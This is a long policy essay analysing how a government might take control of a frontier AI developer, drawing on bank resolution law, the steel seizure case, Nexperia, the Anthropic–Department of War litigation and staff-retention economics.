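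The state can also reduce the interest it owes after a long dispute by paying the undisputed amount on the day of the takeover. The final ruling on Northern Rock came more than four years after the nationalisation, and in the laundry case the courts added interest of 6 percent a year to the unpaid rent. If the state paid D's owners the undisputed 300 at once and they won the full 800 four years later, simple interest at the same rate would add 120 to the remaining 500. The state would owe no interest on the 300, and shareholders who need money would not have to wait for the ruling to receive that part.

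## When owners and managers refuse

D's owners might refuse to give up the company even if the state offered them the full 800. Some would expect the shares to keep rising, and the founders may care more about running the company than about the money. Bank resolution avoids this problem because it doesn't require the owners' consent. Economists have a good explanation of why this is reasonable for a bank, but it depends on the owners having almost nothing left.

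### Why control changes hands in bad times

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton describe an entrepreneur with an idea and an investor with money. The investor wants only a return, while the entrepreneur also enjoys running the firm. They can't write a contract that covers every future decision, so they must agree on who decides. Under some conditions, the best arrangement leaves the entrepreneur in charge while things go well and hands control to the investor after a bad signal that both can observe. An ordinary loan does roughly this, because a missed payment gives the lender power over the firm.

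Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole applied similar reasoning to banks in *The Prudential Regulation of Banks* (1994). Shareholders like risk, since they keep the profits and can't lose more than their stake. Creditors gain nothing extra from a very good year, so they are cautious, which is why they should take charge when a bank does badly. The prospect of losing control also gives managers a reason to do well. A bank's creditors are mostly small depositors without the time or knowledge to supervise it, so a regulator acts for them and uses a low capital ratio as the signal to take control.

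Bank B fits this theory well, since its owners gain from a bet that is worth nothing on average. D's owners can also profit from a risk that falls mostly on others, even when D is far from insolvency. Suppose a new model would add 100 to D's value but have a 10 percent chance of causing 3,000 of damage, for which D would be liable. Without the model, the owners' stake is worth 800. With it, they have a 90 percent chance of holding 900 and a 10 percent chance of holding nothing, which is worth 810 on average, so they release it. For society as a whole, the model adds 100 of value and causes 300 of expected damage.

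Success makes D's owners slightly more careful about this bet. If their shares were worth 1,600, releasing the model would leave them with 1,530 on average, so they would not release it. But a bigger company usually gains more from each new model, and if this one added 200, they would release it.

So limited liability still leaves the public with most of the loss, but it gives the state no reason to wait until D is in financial trouble before taking control. The trigger would have to be a measure of danger, which at D tends to rise with success. That weakens the argument that the threat of losing control disciplines managers. A bank's managers avoid losing control by running the bank well, while D's managers could avoid it by building less capable models, which the state might welcome, or by hiding what their models can do, which it would not.

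Aghion and Bolton's starting point, that nobody can write down every decision in advance, applies better here. If the state knows exactly what it wants, such as switching a model off, a stop order is enough. It needs control of the company only when the danger depends on hundreds of decisions that can't be spelled out in an order, such as who may touch the weights or which staff warnings to investigate.

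The theory also assumes that the party taking control bears the losses. The FDIC's insurance fund pays when the FDIC closes a bank too late. No agency would pay the 3,000 if it left D alone, and an agency in charge of D might have its own uses for the model. The state's incentives would differ from the owners' and may or may not be better.

### How bank law handles refusal

Regulators can seize a bank without a shareholder vote. The Comptroller of the Currency may appoint a receiver or conservator for a national bank without notice or a hearing, and the bank then has 30 days to sue, according to OpenJurist's *12 USC 191*. A conservator can also have any lawsuit involving the bank paused for up to 45 days, under the U.S. Code.

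Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act covers whole financial groups. According to GovInfo's *§ 5382. Judicial review*, the Treasury Secretary first notifies the company. If its board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. If the board refuses, the Secretary has to get permission from the federal trial court in Washington before the seizure.

If the court hasn't ruled within 24 hours, the Secretary wins automatically, according to Justia. The judge may consider only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" (roughly, whether he had no reasonable basis) in finding that the firm is a financial company and is in default or in danger of it. If the judge rules against the Secretary, the Secretary may correct the petition and refile it immediately.

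Merrill (2013), a law professor, told a congressional committee that this procedure makes judges a rubber stamp, since they have one day to deal with a complicated dispute and cannot consider five of the seven findings that the law requires the executive to make. He also objected that anyone who reveals the case can go to prison for up to five years. The obvious defence is that a run like SVB's moves fast, and news of a hearing would only have made it faster.

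After the seizure, the law makes it hard for owners to win any remedy other than money, as the Financial Stability Board advises. The 2008 law that let the Treasury rescue banks is similar. According to CounselStack's *Judicial review and related matters*, judges may overturn arbitrary decisions under that law but may not issue injunctions against the Treasury's main rescue powers, except to remedy a constitutional violation.

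### The same rules with 800 at stake

A one-day review makes sense for Bank B and much less sense for D. Suppose there is an even chance that a proposed takeover is a mistake, and a ten-day hearing would expose 40 percent of mistaken takeovers. On average, the hearing would then avoid 20 percent of the loss a mistaken takeover causes.

At Bank B, news of the hearing would start a run, and the forced sale would destroy 21. At D, the cost of waiting depends on how soon the damage would occur. Suppose it is spread evenly over a year. In the earlier examples, a takeover of D costs 240 and prevents 2,400 of damage. If a stop order is already in force, the takeover costs another 180 and prevents another 900.

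| | Bank B | Developer D | D under a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken takeover | 3 | 240 | 180 |
| Expected saving from a ten-day hearing | 0.6 | 48 | 36 |
| Expected cost of waiting ten days | 21 | 33 | 12 |

On these numbers, a hearing for D is worthwhile, especially if officials first order D to stop. If all the damage would come within ten days, waiting would lead to a loss of 1,200, so a judge should rule the same day. A statute could therefore allow the quick procedure only when officials show that a stop order can't contain the danger for ten days.

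The judge would also need to consider more than Title II allows. It is easy to tell whether D is an AI developer, but the parties would mostly argue about whether a milder order would be enough, and a Title II judge can't consider that question about a bank. The time a judge has for review also matters. When a judge had over a year to examine a federal finding that the insurer MetLife could endanger the financial system, she threw it out.

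Title II protects directors who consent in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors. At Bank B, such a director gives away at most 1. According to FindLaw, consent also ends the company's right to appeal. At D, where the owners have 800 at stake, a handful of directors, perhaps hoping for a job under the new management, could therefore give up the only chance to contest a takeover. It would be better to protect D's directors when they hand over control but let the shareholders continue the case without them.

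Limiting the owners to money is reasonable at a bank, where the claim is small and reversing a sale would upset customers who had relied on it. At D the claim could be enormous, and money would not restore the company's lead over its rivals or give the public back an independent developer. But if a judge mistakenly returned D to its owners, they might release the dangerous model, and nobody could undo that. Since a mistake either way may be permanent, the court should decide early, and officials should change as little as possible until it does. The takeover could then be reversed for a short period, after which the owners could recover only money.

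### The steel mills

The best-known American case of a government seizing thriving companies lasted less than eight weeks. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close most of the country's steel mills. President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize them and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to continue managing the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued.

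In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave it to him. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 contained a power to requisition property, but the government had not followed the Act's procedure, which it considered too slow and cumbersome for the crisis.

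Government lawyers argued that the companies could wait and claim money later. The Court didn't make them wait, partly because the harm from government operation of a working business would be difficult or even impossible to measure. A law limiting D's owners to money would therefore face a serious objection, though Congress can restrict remedies in ways that a president acting alone can't.

Lawyers cite Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion more than any other part of the ruling. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has rejected it. A takeover statute would therefore put a president who seized D in the strongest position. Without one, the president would risk losing in court, as Truman did.

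Truman returned the mills at once, and the strike went ahead. Returning them was easy because the managers had stayed and the mills had kept making the same steel. If officials took over D to change what it does, they would leave much more to undo.

### Nexperia

A government may also win control of a company's headquarters without controlling the company. The Chinese technology group Wingtech has owned Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that supplies the car industry, since 2018. In October 2025 the Dutch government announced that it had effectively taken control of Nexperia in late September on national security grounds. Also in October, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech.

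China responded by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers. China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. The Dutch government gave up its control in November, calling this a "show of goodwill".

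The court's measures outlasted the government's. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reports that Zhang remained suspended after a ruling in February 2026, and that an independent administrator kept the voting rights on Wingtech's shares. The court also ordered an investigation of the company. It saw signs that Zhang, expecting sanctions, had changed strategy without consulting colleagues, and that the company had stopped honouring agreements with the Dutch economics ministry.

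In February, Nexperia called its business "healthy and resilient", though the managers who said so owed their positions partly to the court. Its supply chain was in worse shape. The Chinese unit accused headquarters of cutting off shipments of silicon wafers, and headquarters accused the Chinese unit of ignoring instructions.

Wingtech has fought back mainly in China. It is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and other defendants for helping to enforce the Dutch measures (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A Chinese court also froze $318 million of Nexperia's assets (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

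In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw some of their Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if they don't. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the order had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia are now looking for investors who might buy a stake. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

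Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's shares lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026. Some of that loss may have causes other than the takeover, but an owner with this much to lose has little reason to stop fighting. More than a year after the takeover, the company's headquarters was cooperating with the Dutch authorities, but its owner opposed them in two countries.

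The Nexperia case suggests that a state can separate control from ownership fairly easily inside its own borders. A similar order against D would bind its American offices and computers, but it might do little about a foreign subsidiary that held a copy of the model, particularly if the host government also wanted the model.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The only public fight so far in which a government tried to coerce a frontier developer began because officials wanted fewer safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. That autumn the department asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons.

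The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

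Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company.

Anthropic could easily have borne the loss of the contract. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*), about 1,900 times the contract's maximum value. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic told a court that cancellations might reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

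The two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. The California judge made this point in her ruling of 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that officials had no good evidence of a risk. Their justification was a four-page memo about fears of a hidden "backdoor", but Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department had it. The day after the formal designation, a senior official had emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here" about the draft contract.

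Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case. Hegseth had also relied on a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk of "any person" tampering with a system, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore didn't need to find bad intentions, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority also decided that the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand had made no difference. The dissenting judge read the 2018 law as requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

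In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

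Outside commentators disagree about which side was trying to control the other. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, argues that the California ruling underrated the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials took the opposite side before the D.C. Circuit, warning that developers will avoid safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

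Both arguments have some force, and the department could have met Thayer's concern by buying from someone else, as the California judge said it was free to do. The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerned the department's own purchasing, where judges have good reason to defer. A takeover would affect all of a company's customers and owners, so judges would probably treat it more like the broader punishment in the California case. The main lesson of that case for drafters is that angry statements by officials can become evidence. If D had campaigned against a takeover law and a minister called the company arrogant on the day of the seizure, D's lawyers would argue that the safety finding was an excuse.

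The Defense Production Act would also have been a poor basis for taking over a dangerous developer. It lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue and direct scarce supplies, but its requisition power lapsed in 1953. It is also designed to get more out of companies, which makes it poorly suited to stopping one. Even as a way to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, it was doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were such terms. Hegseth chose the blacklist instead, so no court has tested the argument.

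### What a resisting developer could do

D could sue in two courts on the same day under two statutes. Anthropic did this and got opposite results. A takeover law could prevent this by naming one court for all challenges, as Title II does. D would also find plenty of support. The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs backing Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In April the D.C. Circuit still refused an emergency suspension of the blacklisting, after weighing the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict.

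D could also rush to release its new model before officials acted. If it put the model on sale, they could still order it to switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. If it published the weights, thousands of people could copy them and nobody could take them back, so a takeover would prevent much less harm. A bank's receiver, by contrast, can often recover money that managers moved out just before the failure.

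Whether owners would lose or gain by publishing the weights depends partly on the compensation they expect from a takeover. Suppose that publishing would make a takeover pointless and leave them with an ordinary business worth 300. If they expect 800 from a takeover, publishing costs them 500. If they expect only the liquidation value of 50, they gain 250 by publishing. Underpaying the owners could therefore cause the release that the takeover was supposed to prevent.

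Moving abroad would be hard for D because it can send its weights to another country in hours, but not its data centres. The state could ask cloud companies to block the transfer and stop renting to D. Those companies might hesitate, because they may own shares in the developers they supply. Grogan reports that Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic was worth $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon was still willing to report Fable 5.

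Customers may be D's best allies. The Dutch government gave up control of Nexperia less than two months after announcing it, while carmakers in several countries were short of chips. Even Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which shows how difficult a sudden halt would have been. The state can weaken this pressure by keeping D's harmless products running, much as the FDIC reopens a failed bank on Monday morning. Some of D's customers would probably still move to open models. The Cairo Review points out that government intervention makes these models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access.

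### Consent given in advance

In Aghion and Bolton's theory, the parties agree to the change of control before anyone knows how the firm will do. A bank's owners do something similar when they apply for a charter and deposit insurance, knowing that a regulator may one day take the bank from them. A government could ask AI developers to agree in advance to a similar condition.

D's articles of incorporation could transfer the votes on D's shares to a trustee for a fixed period if an independent agency made a specified finding and a court confirmed it. The owners would keep their shares. The Dutch court did much the same to Wingtech, which had not agreed to this in advance. If the clause were published, investors would know about the risk when they bought, and the share price would reflect it.

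A company would accept the clause most easily while it was small. Grogan puts Anthropic's value at $4.1 billion in April 2022, less than a three-hundredth of its value on the day it went public. A clause that creates a 5 percent chance of the owners losing half of their stake would have an expected cost to them of about $0.1 billion at that size, but $20 billion at D's size of $800 billion. D would want something valuable in return.

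Public money would not be enough, because the companies that most need such a clause are the least likely to need a grant. Anthropic's share offering shows how much a developer can raise without public money. The Cairo Review mentions the federal stake in the chipmaker Intel and President Trump's interest in similar stakes in AI companies. Shares in a developer would give the state a vote, but also a financial reason to let a profitable model stay on the market.

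Computing power gives the state more leverage, because developers depend on a few cloud companies and on government help with chips, electricity and building permits. A government could grant fast permits for new data centres only to developers that accept the clause. D could decline and build more slowly, so its consent would be a real choice, but a rival that accepted might overtake it.

A licence would require any company that wanted to train a model above a set capability threshold to accept the clause. One objection is that a company with no other way to stay in business hasn't really consented. Banks are in the same position, since they can't lawfully take deposits without permission, but anyone who founds or buys a bank knows the terms beforehand. D's owners didn't, because they built their company when there was no such licence.

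American courts distinguish between dangerous and ordinary products when the government attaches conditions to selling them, and a careful drafter could use that distinction. In the pesticide case that Monsanto brought, the Supreme Court treated the disclosure of secret data as part of a voluntary exchange, because the company knew the terms when it applied for permission to sell its products. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers, by choosing to sell raisins, had accepted a requirement to hand over part of their crop in some years. The Court disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," and the Court held that being allowed to sell an ordinary product is not a special favour from the state.

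A model that can carry out serious cyberattacks looks more like a pesticide than a raisin. But the companies in the pesticide case gave up some data, while D would give up control of the whole business, so judges might well ask whether such a large condition is proportionate. The clause would be easier to defend if it applied only to future models above the threshold, took effect only after a published finding of danger, and preserved the owners' right to compensation. D could then avoid it by not building such models.

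According to the Cairo Review, the June executive order on AI rejected a licensing system and offered developers a voluntary 30-day period in which the government could test models before release. The framework that followed was unpublished, so nobody could meaningfully agree to it. In the Anthropic dispute, the department demanded new terms after the two sides had already been working together, and threatened penalties that reached far beyond the contract. The agency should therefore be unable to change a takeover clause on its own or use it in disputes over what the government may do with the model.

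Even a clause that courts uphold will not make D's managers hand over passwords. Bank supervisors can rely on examiners who already know the bank, and a licence could require something similar. The trustee could hold a second set of access credentials and test them every year, so that one administrator's refusal could not delay a lawful transfer.

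## Keeping the staff

A spare set of passwords would get the state into Developer D's computers, but the state would still need people who know how to run them. A bank resolution authority needs staff too, and it can usually keep enough of them for the few weeks that matter because most employees of a failed bank can't find a better job at short notice. The state would have more trouble keeping D's staff, since many of them would have a better job to go to by the end of the day.

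### How a failed bank keeps its people

Banks in the euro area prepare to keep essential staff during a resolution while they are still healthy. The Single Resolution Board's *Operational guidance on operational continuity in resolution* (2025) asks each bank to list the roles whose vacancy would threaten its vital services. A role belongs on the list if nobody of similar ability could take it over in a reasonable time, for example because there are few suitable candidates. The bank then plans how to keep the people in those roles, for at least twelve months in the Board's example, with bonuses that it can award at short notice and pay in instalments to those who stay. It also trains substitutes and rehearses sudden departures.

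The Board does not expect banks to write contracts that automatically lengthen an employee's notice period when resolution begins. Labour law may forbid such clauses, and they could make it harder to reorganise the bank afterwards. So banks mostly have to persuade staff to stay.

Persuasion and planning work better for some jobs than for others. The continuity arrangements in the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) are mainly for transactional services, such as IT, that a contract can describe. The Board considers them unsuitable for work that involves taking risks or making strategic judgements. Research at a frontier AI developer fits that description.

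Late on the day the FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank, it emailed the staff an offer of 45 days of employment at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). The bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. An FDIC spokesperson told Bloomberg (2023) that asking staff to work through the resolution is standard practice and one of the first things the agency does.

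The extra pay was modest, since half a salary for 45 days is about 6 percent of a year's pay, or roughly $12,000 for somebody who earns $200,000. Staff weren't waiting for their annual bonuses either, which they had received hours before the takeover, according to Maruf (2023) in *SVB employees received bonuses hours before bank shutdown, reports say*. But by staying they could earn more than usual while the FDIC looked for a buyer, instead of looking for work at the same time as thousands of colleagues. The FDIC found a buyer in seventeen days. Employees had lost millions of dollars in company shares, according to Fortune (2023), but this gave them little reason to leave, because leaving wouldn't recover the money.

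A group of SVB's bankers moved to HSBC, and First Citizens, which had bought most of SVB, sued HSBC, alleging that it had induced a mass resignation and taken trade secrets. HSBC replied that First Citizens had agreed to pay the employees only until it decided whether to hire them, Claims Journal (2024) reports. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed most of the claims but let those about trade secrets and breach of contract continue. She wrote that the allegations against most defendants showed only "a failed bank and employees decamping to a better business opportunity", according to Banking Dive. In May 2026 the court again dismissed most of the case, partly because it had no jurisdiction over some defendants (Weld 2026, *HSBC Defeats Most Claims In First Citizens' Poaching Suit*).

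### Why Developer D's people could leave

D would have more money than a failed bank to keep its staff. European rules limit the bonuses that a bank without sound capital may pay, but D has plenty of capital. However, it would need to spend far more than the FDIC did, because its employees have much more to lose.

A researcher at D might earn $500,000 a year and hold $8 million in shares that will become hers over the next four years if she stays. The FDIC's terms would give her about $31,000 extra. If the takeover cut the value of D's shares from 800 to 300, her $8 million would fall to $3 million. A rival could offer to make up the $5 million difference, and would probably consider her worth more than that.

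Paying the shareholders in full would not necessarily keep her. If the state bought every share for cash, she could leave and keep the money from the shares she already owned. Even paying the undisputed 300 immediately would give employees the means to leave. It would be better to treat her unearned shares separately and pay her their pre-takeover value in cash, at $2 million a year, for as long as she stayed. Part of the compensation would then also serve as retention pay.

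This would have less effect on the most senior people. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman has a $30 billion stake in the company, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). He is an extreme case, but the blogger jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a surprising share of the core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Such people care more about the company's purpose, their standing and interesting problems than about another million.

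The law mostly favors the employees. In California, as jhallard points out, companies can't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers are free to join a rival. They may not take secret files, but the HSBC case suggests that courts give a company limited help when its main complaint is that its people left. The state can't order anyone to work either. It can appoint a new chief executive, but that person can't make a researcher work 80 hours a week.

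The government has some power over staff from abroad, many of whom work on visas. It could renew visas faster for people who stay at D, or require security clearances that some foreign staff could not get. jhallard thinks that interfering with visas could do more damage than seizing computers or data. A researcher who worries about losing the right to live in the country has a strong reason to take a job elsewhere.

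### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and it took them three days to organise. On Friday, 17 November, the board of the company's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. GeekWire has reconstructed what followed from court exhibits in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the company's founders. Greg Brockman, the president, and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned that night, as did a handful of other researchers.

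By Saturday evening Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered jobs to Altman and key members of his team. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday night, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

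Microsoft's offer seems to have mattered at least as much as the signatures. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, testified in 2026 that it "changed the calculus" for the board and made the employees' threat much more credible, as Luciano-Adams reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft estimated that matching the staff's pay and the shares they had not yet earned would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee. That was 29 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation at the time.

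The same percentage of D would be about 230 billion dollars, which no rival is likely to pay. But D's workforce would probably be larger and hold a smaller share of the company, and a rival would not have to hire everyone. In 2023, the software company Salesforce bid for OpenAI's staff as well as Microsoft. Its chief executive offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who applied, according to Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*.

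It is hard to know how many of the 747 would have left. Their letter said only that they "may choose to resign" (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*), and signing became easier as more colleagues signed. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors at the $86 billion valuation, and Fortune (2023) described that sale as almost certain to fall through without Altman. Loyalty and self-interest both favoured his return, so the episode gives little idea of what staff would do if the two conflicted.

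The OpenAI staff revolt was also against a board, not a government. The directors gave hardly any explanation for dismissing Sam Altman, and they could end the crisis by reinstating him. A government that had published evidence of danger might persuade some of D's employees that the takeover was right, particularly those who work on safety. It could also warn D's rivals that any company that hired D's research team to build the same model would face the same orders. But a government that backed down whenever staff threatened to leave would have no takeover power, so it would have to be prepared to lose some of them.

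Departures would matter for safety as well as for the company's value. Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned at the time that a collapse would scatter OpenAI's teams and create more competitors. Researchers who left D could not lawfully take the model's weights, but they would remember how they built it. If a hundred of them joined a company with weaker safeguards, the takeover would have moved part of the danger out of the state's control.

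### Slowing down without a walkout

D could also lose its place at the frontier even if almost all its staff stayed. jhallard sketches how this might happen at a developer that the government forces to remove a model's refusals. Nobody resigns at first. People work fewer late nights, write more formally and spend time on records that will protect them if something goes wrong. The company delivers the altered model, but takes twice as long as usual.

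Then three or four important people leave within a month. jhallard expects the first to be senior safety researchers, who have strong convictions and can afford to give up their shares. The company has to reorganise their teams, and their successors take over fragile systems that only the people who left fully understood. Managers spend their time on this instead of the next model, which delays even teams that had nothing to do with the government's demand. Later the staff's shares lose value, and those who came for the money leave too. If the government also requires security clearances, the company splits into groups that can't talk freely to one another.

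This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, and jhallard calls the scenario a thought experiment with invented details. The most convincing part is the claim that nobody can write down how to build a frontier model. Much depends on particular people's judgement about which experiments to trust, and on how well those people work together. Meta recruited top researchers from its rivals with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but according to jhallard, writing in early 2026, it still hadn't regained a place among the leading American developers.

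D could lose its lead without a single resignation if its staff worked a little more slowly. At two-thirds of their usual pace, they would take nine months to finish a six-month project, and D's rivals are only a few months behind.

The scenario fits a takeover on safety grounds less well. It starts with a government that wants a developer to drop its safeguards, which is why safety researchers leave first. If the state took D over to stop a dangerous release, safety researchers might be the most willing to stay, and the staff who most wanted to build the next model might leave. Slower work would also not be a loss if the state's aim was to slow D down.

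### What automation changes

The strongest objection to all this also comes from jhallard. Frontier developers are trying to automate as much of their own research and engineering as they can. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure because they could all quit, but if it came to depend on 15 executives in charge of automated research, it would be more like a defence contractor, which governments are used to dealing with. A patient government could therefore wait until the staff had less bargaining power.

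METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that AI may be speeding up the work. But more computing power and more employees could account for part of that gain, and well-specified tasks need the least judgement. The estimate doesn't show how many researchers the company could lose before the pace fell. jhallard says it is an open question whether a last group of perhaps 50 people will keep their influence indefinitely, and that nobody inside the companies knows the answer either.

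Automation may also be the wrong thing to rely on in a takeover on safety grounds, because the system that replaces D's researchers is likely to be D's most capable model, the one that worries the state. If officials switch it off, D depends on its human staff again, and those who remain have lost their best tool. If officials leave it running, they let a model they consider dangerous build its successor. Amodei's proposed speed limit would also make D depend on its human staff for 60 to 90 days.

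Waiting would probably also raise the price of D, and it would give the executives more power as the number of researchers fell. That helps the state only if it can replace the executives or win them over.

### Two reasons for wanting the staff

The number of staff the state has to keep depends on what it wants D for. A state that wants D to stay at the frontier, perhaps for military reasons or because it fears a foreign competitor, needs hundreds of researchers who work hard and trust the people in charge. A state that only wants to secure or halt the model might need a few dozen people, enthusiastic or not, who know where the copies of the weights are, who has access to them and how to shut the systems down safely.

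These people would also be easier to replace. Security engineers and data centre operators work in many industries, and D could train deputies in advance, as euro-area banks do. The Single Resolution Board also suggests that banks consider agreements with outside firms that could fill important roles. A cloud company that already runs D's computers could do some of this work.

| Tool | To keep D at the frontier | To secure or halt the model |
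|---|---|---|
| Existing contracts continue | Needed, but doesn't prevent resignations or low effort | Enough for most of the staff for a few weeks |
| Cash for staying | Weak, since the key people are already rich | Strong, since the group is small and the period short |
| Cash in place of lost shares | Essential | Useful for a few people |
| Trained deputies | Weak, since much of the knowledge is unwritten | Strong |
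| Keeping trusted leaders | Very important | Optional, and risky if they oppose the takeover |

Suppose D needs 500 researchers to stay at the frontier, and each holds $8 million in unvested shares, like the researcher in the earlier example. Replacing those shares in full would cost $4 billion. If 60 people could secure the model, offering each of them $1 million to stay for a year would cost the state $60 million. Even the $4 billion is only half a percent of D's value, and far less than the $240 billion that a takeover might destroy. A government that could afford the takeover could afford the retention pay. But money might not decide whether the researchers stay, and it can't buy the effort they used to make without being asked.

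A state might also want something between these two aims, such as having D make the dangerous model safe enough to sell. For that it would need the safety researchers and many of the people who trained the model, but not the whole company at full speed. These people would probably be easier to keep than the rest, because many of them already consider the work important. Officials would therefore have to decide what they want before the offers go out on the first evening. The FDIC offered all of SVB's staff the same terms, but doing that at D would waste money on people the state didn't need and offer too little to the people it did.

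Keeping people can also conflict with keeping the model secure. An angry employee with access to the weights is more dangerous inside the building than outside it, so the state should immediately withdraw access from everyone who doesn't need it, though it could keep them on the payroll. If D paid its 500 researchers $2 million each to stay at home for a year, it would cost $1 billion, and those who accepted would not be building the same model for a rival that year. But they could resign at any time, and those most eager to continue the work probably would.

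## Running the company and giving it back

The state may need sixty of D's employees or five hundred, depending on what it intends to do with the company. Bank law sets the purpose of a takeover in advance. The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, which covers the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, allows a conservator to do whatever is necessary to make the company sound and solvent, carry on its business and preserve its assets, but requires a receiver to liquidate it.

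Neither instruction works for D, which is already sound and solvent. A conservator with a duty to preserve D's assets could hardly switch off a model that earns $25 billion of the company's $42 billion a year, and a liquidator would have to sell that model to somebody. A takeover law would need to state a different purpose, such as reducing the danger while keeping as much of the ordinary business going as possible. It should also rank these two goals, because they will often conflict.

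### What to continue and what to halt

| What D does | Under public control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sells its older models | Continue | Customers may leave anyway |
| Sells the dangerous model | Halt, or limit to vetted customers | It brings in most of the profit |
| Uses its models internally | Restrict | Safety work and work on the next model can look alike |
| Trains the next model | Halt | D falls behind its rivals |
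| Guards the model files | Continue and strengthen | Every official with access is another possible leak |
| Does safety research | Continue and expand | The researchers need the dangerous model |

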